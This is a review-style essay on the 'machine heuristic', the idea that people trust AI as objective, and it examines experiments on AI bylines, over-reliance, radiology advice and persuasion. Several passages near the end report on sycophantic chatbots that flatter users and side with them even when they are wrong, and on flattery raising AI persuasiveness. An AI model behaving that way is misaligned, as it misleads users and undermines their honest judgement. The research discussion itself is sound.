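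Sundar's original rule was about machines choosing stories, as a news aggregator does, but most of these experiments are about machines writing them. Choosing stories looks like sorting, which people might happily leave to a computer, while writing involves deciding what the facts mean. Researchers who extended the rule to authorship also had to assume that people would judge the two tasks alike, and the credibility penalty is evidence mainly against that assumption.

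### Does the shortcut need attention?

Eun-Ju Lee, who co-wrote the 31-study meta-analysis, raises a more basic objection about when the heuristic should operate at all. She starts from the "computers are social actors" research led by her doctoral adviser, Clifford Nass. As *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) summarises it, people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers and judge their personalities, even while recognising that they are machines.

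*Source orientation in human computer interaction* reports a test of whether people who are polite to a computer are really being polite to its programmer. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, whereas they should have responded alike if people think of the programmer in either case. The machine heuristic also depends on this result, because a belief about machines can only affect people who see the machine as the source.

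The machine heuristic and the "social actors" view explain people's responses to computers differently. On the "social actors" view, people treat computers socially because they respond mindlessly, out of habit and without thinking about what they are dealing with. The two views predict different reactions from a tired commuter who glances at a weather report by an algorithm. If the machine heuristic is at work, the byline should affect the commuter more than an attentive reader, since people lean on shortcuts when they make little effort. If the "social actors" view is right, the commuter should treat the algorithm like any other reporter, and the byline should make little difference.

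Lee resolves the conflict by limiting the machine heuristic to people who are thinking about the source and have had their expectations upset. The commuter who skims the forecast responds as if to a human. If the commuter notices the byline and then reads a sly joke about the mayor in the forecast, they have a reason to think about what machines are like, and their beliefs about machines affect their response. Sundar had already allowed that people can use heuristics in careful thinking, so Lee's solution need not conflict with his model, but it does mean that the shortcut would operate much less often than researchers have assumed.

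Some evidence supports the part about attention. In Waddell's experiment, the byline affected credibility only among people who had been told about the author in advance. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, using Airbnb profiles that were all written by humans. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, which would give them a reason to wonder about each one. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, found that people remember poorly whether content came from an AI or a human. They may never have paid attention to the source, or they may have noticed it and forgotten.

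Paying attention to the source made people think worse of the AI in both the news and the Airbnb experiments. If noticing the source brings the favourable heuristic to mind, people should have thought better of it. Lee's model fits these results only if the beliefs that come to mind are unfavourable, which again leaves the problem of predicting which beliefs will come to mind.

When Kim and colleagues compared studies by how strongly participants were oriented towards the source, the results leaned the way they expected but were not statistically significant. This was a weak test because the studies also differed in many other ways. Ptaszek and Metzger based their experiment on Lee's theory and found that people mostly rated AI-labelled and human-labelled information as equally credible, but rated human-labelled social media posts slightly higher. Participants also used a similar number of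 cues, and similar ones, for both. Lee's model would predict equal ratings if nothing about the source was surprising, but so would the simpler view that people no longer care much whether an AI wrote something.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary three things at once: the label, whether people are paying attention to the source, and whether the text is what they would expect from it. Lee's model predicts that beliefs about machines will lead people to judge the text differently under the two labels only when they are paying attention to the source and the text surprises them. In her interview with Lin and Chang, she said the model still needed empirical testing, and none of these experiments varied both attention and expectations.

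## Does the machine heuristic explain over-reliance on AI?

People over-rely on an AI system when they act on its output more than its accuracy on the task warrants. Someone who follows bad advice from a computer isn't necessarily applying the machine heuristic, which is a belief about machines in general. People often over-rely on a particular system for reasons that have nothing to do with objectivity.

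Automation bias and algorithm appreciation are also behaviours. Automation bias is following an automated aid even when it is wrong, and algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it. Their opposite, algorithm aversion, is preferring human judgement, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Observing any of these behaviours doesn't show what people believe. But usage varies, and *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) defines algorithm appreciation as the belief that algorithms are smarter and more objective than people. On that definition, algorithm appreciation is largely the same as the machine heuristic, so the heuristic can hardly explain it.

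### Why a radiologist might accept a wrong reading

A radiologist might sign off a chest scan that an AI has marked as clear, when a careful look would have shown her a small tumour. She may have assumed that machines read scans more accurately and impartially than people do, which would be an example of the machine heuristic.

The machine heuristic is not the only possible explanation when a doctor accepts an AI's report on a scan without checking it. She may have forty scans to finish before her shift ends, in which case she might have accepted a colleague's report unchecked too. Or the AI may have been right about the last five hundred scans. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* adds that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules. If the hospital requires a written justification for every disagreement with the AI, agreeing is easier whatever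 she thinks of machines.

These explanations make different predictions. If workload causes her over-reliance, she should catch more errors on a quiet day. If the AI's past reliability is the cause, she should be warier of a new AI with no record. If the heuristic is the cause, she should trust even the new AI more than a human colleague who also has no record.

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI advice on health questions, cites research in which 27.54% of radiologists followed incorrect advice from an assistant system. These radiologists performed no worse on average than the others, so a lack of skill is not an obvious explanation. But the figure doesn't show whether they would have followed a colleague's incorrect advice just as readily.

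The evidence on past reliability is better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those whose assistant had been right before were talked out of their correct answer, compared with 21% of those whose assistant had been wrong. Both groups knew they were dealing with an AI, so a general belief about machines can't explain the difference.

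Students who got no such feedback didn't adjust. The assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for the one that had been right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across the experiments, reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. That high starting point might reflect a general belief about AI, but the assistant might also just have argued well.

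People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to decide whether simulated tissue samples showed a disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common. An AI gave good advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type. In the third experiment, people who began with the AI's help misclassified 37% of those samples, and still misclassified 33% after the researchers switched it off. People who began without help misclassified 7%.

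About 81% of participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. Participants' errors were almost unrelated to how much they trusted AI in healthcare, although the two were clearly correlated in both earlier experiments. The errors continued even when there was no AI to defer to. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a wrong rule from the AI or found it hard to return to careful inspection. The participants were students and online volunteers, but trained clinicians might unlearn such a rule faster.

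### When is it a mistake to defer?

A person can accept a wrong answer from an AI without having relied on it too much. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of scans and a radiologist working alone is right about 80%, and she can't tell which of its readings are wrong. She does best by always following it, even though she will accept a wrong reading about one time in ten. Deferring becomes a mistake when she has good reason to treat a scan differently, such as a visible shadow or a warning that the AI misses small tumours. It is also a mistake to skip a quick check that would probably catch a dangerous error.

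By this standard, many of Vicente and Matute's participants over-relied on the AI. In the first two experiments, the AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly, while people working alone got nearly all of them right. In other tasks, people do better when they take an AI's advice. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that 67 people studied over four weeks were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news while a chatbot was helping them.

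King and Nori (2025) offer a much stronger case for deference in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. They report that Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* case records, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. A physician who overruled the system on such cases out of a general suspicion of machines would usually be rejecting a correct diagnosis.

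That result isn't evidence of how reliable the chatbot on a patient's phone is. A chatbot's reliability depends on both how much accurate information it can draw on and how often it produces a guess when it could indicate uncertainty.

Suppose one model can answer 80 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, giving 12 wrong answers. Another can answer only 40 but guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest, giving three. The first model gives more correct answers, but it is also more likely to mislead a person who never checks. Knowing that both are machines is therefore little help in deciding how far to rely on either.

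### Do people defer to the label?

When asked in the abstract, many people say they don't want to defer to machines. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed 923 Swiss adults about 17 tasks. Participants rated medical diagnosis and weather forecasting as about equally objective (65 and 63 out of 100). But on a scale from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI), their preferred level of AI involvement was 33 for diagnosis and 62 for forecasting. They also considered mistakes in diagnosis much riskier. So seeing a task as objective isn't enough to make people want a machine to do it, though a patient who doesn't want AI involved may still go along with whatever system the hospital uses.

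To test the effect of labeling an agent as human or machine, researchers have to give both the same track record. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports an experiment in which 56 people watched two agents decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The researchers described one agent as a person and the other as a computer algorithm, but generated both agents' choices in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants judged the algorithm's confidence to be 56.8 on average and the person's 48.0. They also rated the algorithm as more trustworthy.

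In a related experiment, 52 people made such choices themselves and could change them after receiving advice. They changed their choices more often when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm. This is among the most direct evidence that a machine label can change what people do.

The experiments are weaker evidence that a belief in machines' objectivity explains the gap in perceived confidence between humans and algorithms. The overall gap disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face, as we would expect if people think algorithms are good at some jobs and not at others. In a final experiment, participants saw one algorithm perform well (79% correct) and another perform badly (54%). After the researchers made the two equally accurate, participants still judged the first to be more confident (58.9 against 55.1), so an expectation of accuracy was enough to produce the effect.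 Detecting a faint pattern in visual noise also gives a human judge little opportunity for favouritism, so a belief that machines are impartial would explain little of the gap in that task.

People's expectations about a particular job could also explain the results of *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024). Students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from fellow students, and could then revise their own. Fu and Hanaki measured reliance as the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between the advice and their first estimate. A student who first says 40%, sees 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5.

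Fu and Hanaki (2026) found that students gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates than to their peers'. ChatGPT's estimates were also better, so on average this was not over-reliance. In an additional experiment, students gave linguistic experts less weight than students in the first experiment had given ChatGPT, but more than students gave ChatGPT under the same procedure in 2025. The weight given to ChatGPT must therefore have fallen between the two experiments. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI detection had changed. People could have lost some confidence in ChatGPT as a detector without changing their minds about whether machines are objective.

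*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) appears to offer stronger support for the heuristic. Hoq and colleagues showed 1,000 people political headlines with ChatGPT's verdict on their accuracy, a political-bias rating from the news service GroundNews, a reversed version of that rating, or no rating or verdict. ChatGPT's verdicts had a fairly even effect across political groups, while conservatives found the GroundNews ratings less persuasive. The researchers take this as a sign that people see AI as more neutral.

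But no group saw the same verdicts attributed to a human fact-checker, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the verdict. "Inaccurate" is a different message from "leans left", and partisans have an obvious reason to react to the second. Despite the paper's title, the GroundNews ratings also raised perceived accuracy, on average, slightly more than ChatGPT did.

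People can follow a machine's advice without seeing the machine as an authority. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received identical moral advice from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". When the advice came with an argument, those who followed it gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6) but found its advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). They gave these ratings after making their moral judgements, so some may have been justifying what they had already decided.

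Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that what an AI says matters more than the fact that it is an AI. In one condition, the assistant gave its answer with only a one-line hint. Students knew the hint came from an AI, but it persuaded only 17% of them on the final question, while a full conversation persuaded 42%.

In another of their experiments, AI advisors were persuasive 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Participants weren't told which kind they had, but almost everyone with an AI advisor guessed correctly, so a belief about machines may have helped. However, about half the people with a human advisor wrongly thought it was an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the others with human advisors. That comparison involved only about 120 people and could have missed a modest effect. Still, the AI seems more likely to have succeeded because its messages were about four times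 as long as the humans' and used mathematics far more often.

### Bias without motives

The machine heuristic often rests on the inference that a machine is unbiased because it has no motives. This is partly right, since a program that marks exams won't favour a friend's child or punish a student for being rude. But bias doesn't always come from motives. Vicente and Matute define bias in an algorithm as a systematic error in its outputs or processes. A bathroom scale has no motives, but it is biased in this sense if it always reads two kilos too heavy.

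Bias can enter an AI through its data. If doctors have long misdiagnosed a disease in patients with a certain feature, an AI that learns from their records will repeat the mistake. Bias can also come from the objective that developers set. A program that ranks news by expected clicks will put stories that provoke outrage higher if they attract more clicks, even though the program has no political views. Other design choices can also introduce bias. If developers set a scanner to flag only near-certain tumours, it will miss more early ones. Choung and colleagues write that AI technologies can "manifest the value system and agency of the designer".

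Unlike the news aggregators of 2008, chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. If a man describes a quarrel with his sister, a chatbot may tell him that he behaved reasonably. Its verdict looks impartial because it has no stake in the quarrel, but it might well tell his sister that she was the reasonable one if she described the same quarrel.

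Flattery may also make people easier to persuade. After adjusting for other tactics, Jones and colleagues found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high in conversations where the advisor flattered the participant. The causation could run the other way, because an advisor may flatter people who are already starting to agree. But flattery in the opening message also predicted success, which makes that explanation less likely.

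### Warning people about flattery

If people follow sycophantic chatbots because they believe the chatbots are objective, a warning that weakens this belief should also reduce the chatbots' influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested such warnings with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label. The other three groups saw either a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being.

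The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings made the chatbot's responses seem slightly less objective (d = -0.11). Neither warning reliably made people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

Perceived objectivity may not drive this kind of influence. Even with the warnings, people felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through those feelings. They also cite earlier research in which flattery affected people who recognised it as insincere, so a compliment can make someone feel better about what they did even if they know it is automatic.

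But the shift in perceived objectivity may have been too small to have a detectable effect on anything else. With a d of 0.11, a randomly chosen person who saw a warning would rate the chatbot as less objective than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warnings had no effect. Suppose that lowering perceived objectivity by one standard deviation lowers people's belief that they were right by half a standard deviation. The warnings would then reduce that belief by only about 0.055 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 5,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and this experiment had about 650. Even if the belief fell by as much as perceived objectivity did, the effect would be 0.11, smaller than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues designed the study to detect.

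The results for that belief fit either explanation. The two warnings changed it by an estimated -0.08 and -0.09, in the hoped-for direction, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about -0.2 to just above zero. They therefore include both no effect and a reduction larger than 0.15. The evidence on making amends is firmer for the longer warning, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09. An effect as small as the one in the calculation is still possible.

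The experiment also tested the machine heuristic only indirectly. Participants judged how objective one chatbot seemed in one conversation, not whether machines are objective in general. They probably learned nothing new from the plain AI label, so its lack of effect doesn't show that they didn't already believe machines are objective. The warnings also lowered moral trust in the chatbot more than they lowered its perceived objectivity, so if the chatbot's influence had fallen, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

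A more decisive experiment would need to lower perceived objectivity much further. Researchers could tell half the participants, truthfully, that the chatbot had been instructed to take their side. If those participants saw it as far less objective but became just as convinced as the others that they were right, perceived objectivity could hardly be the source of the chatbot's influence.
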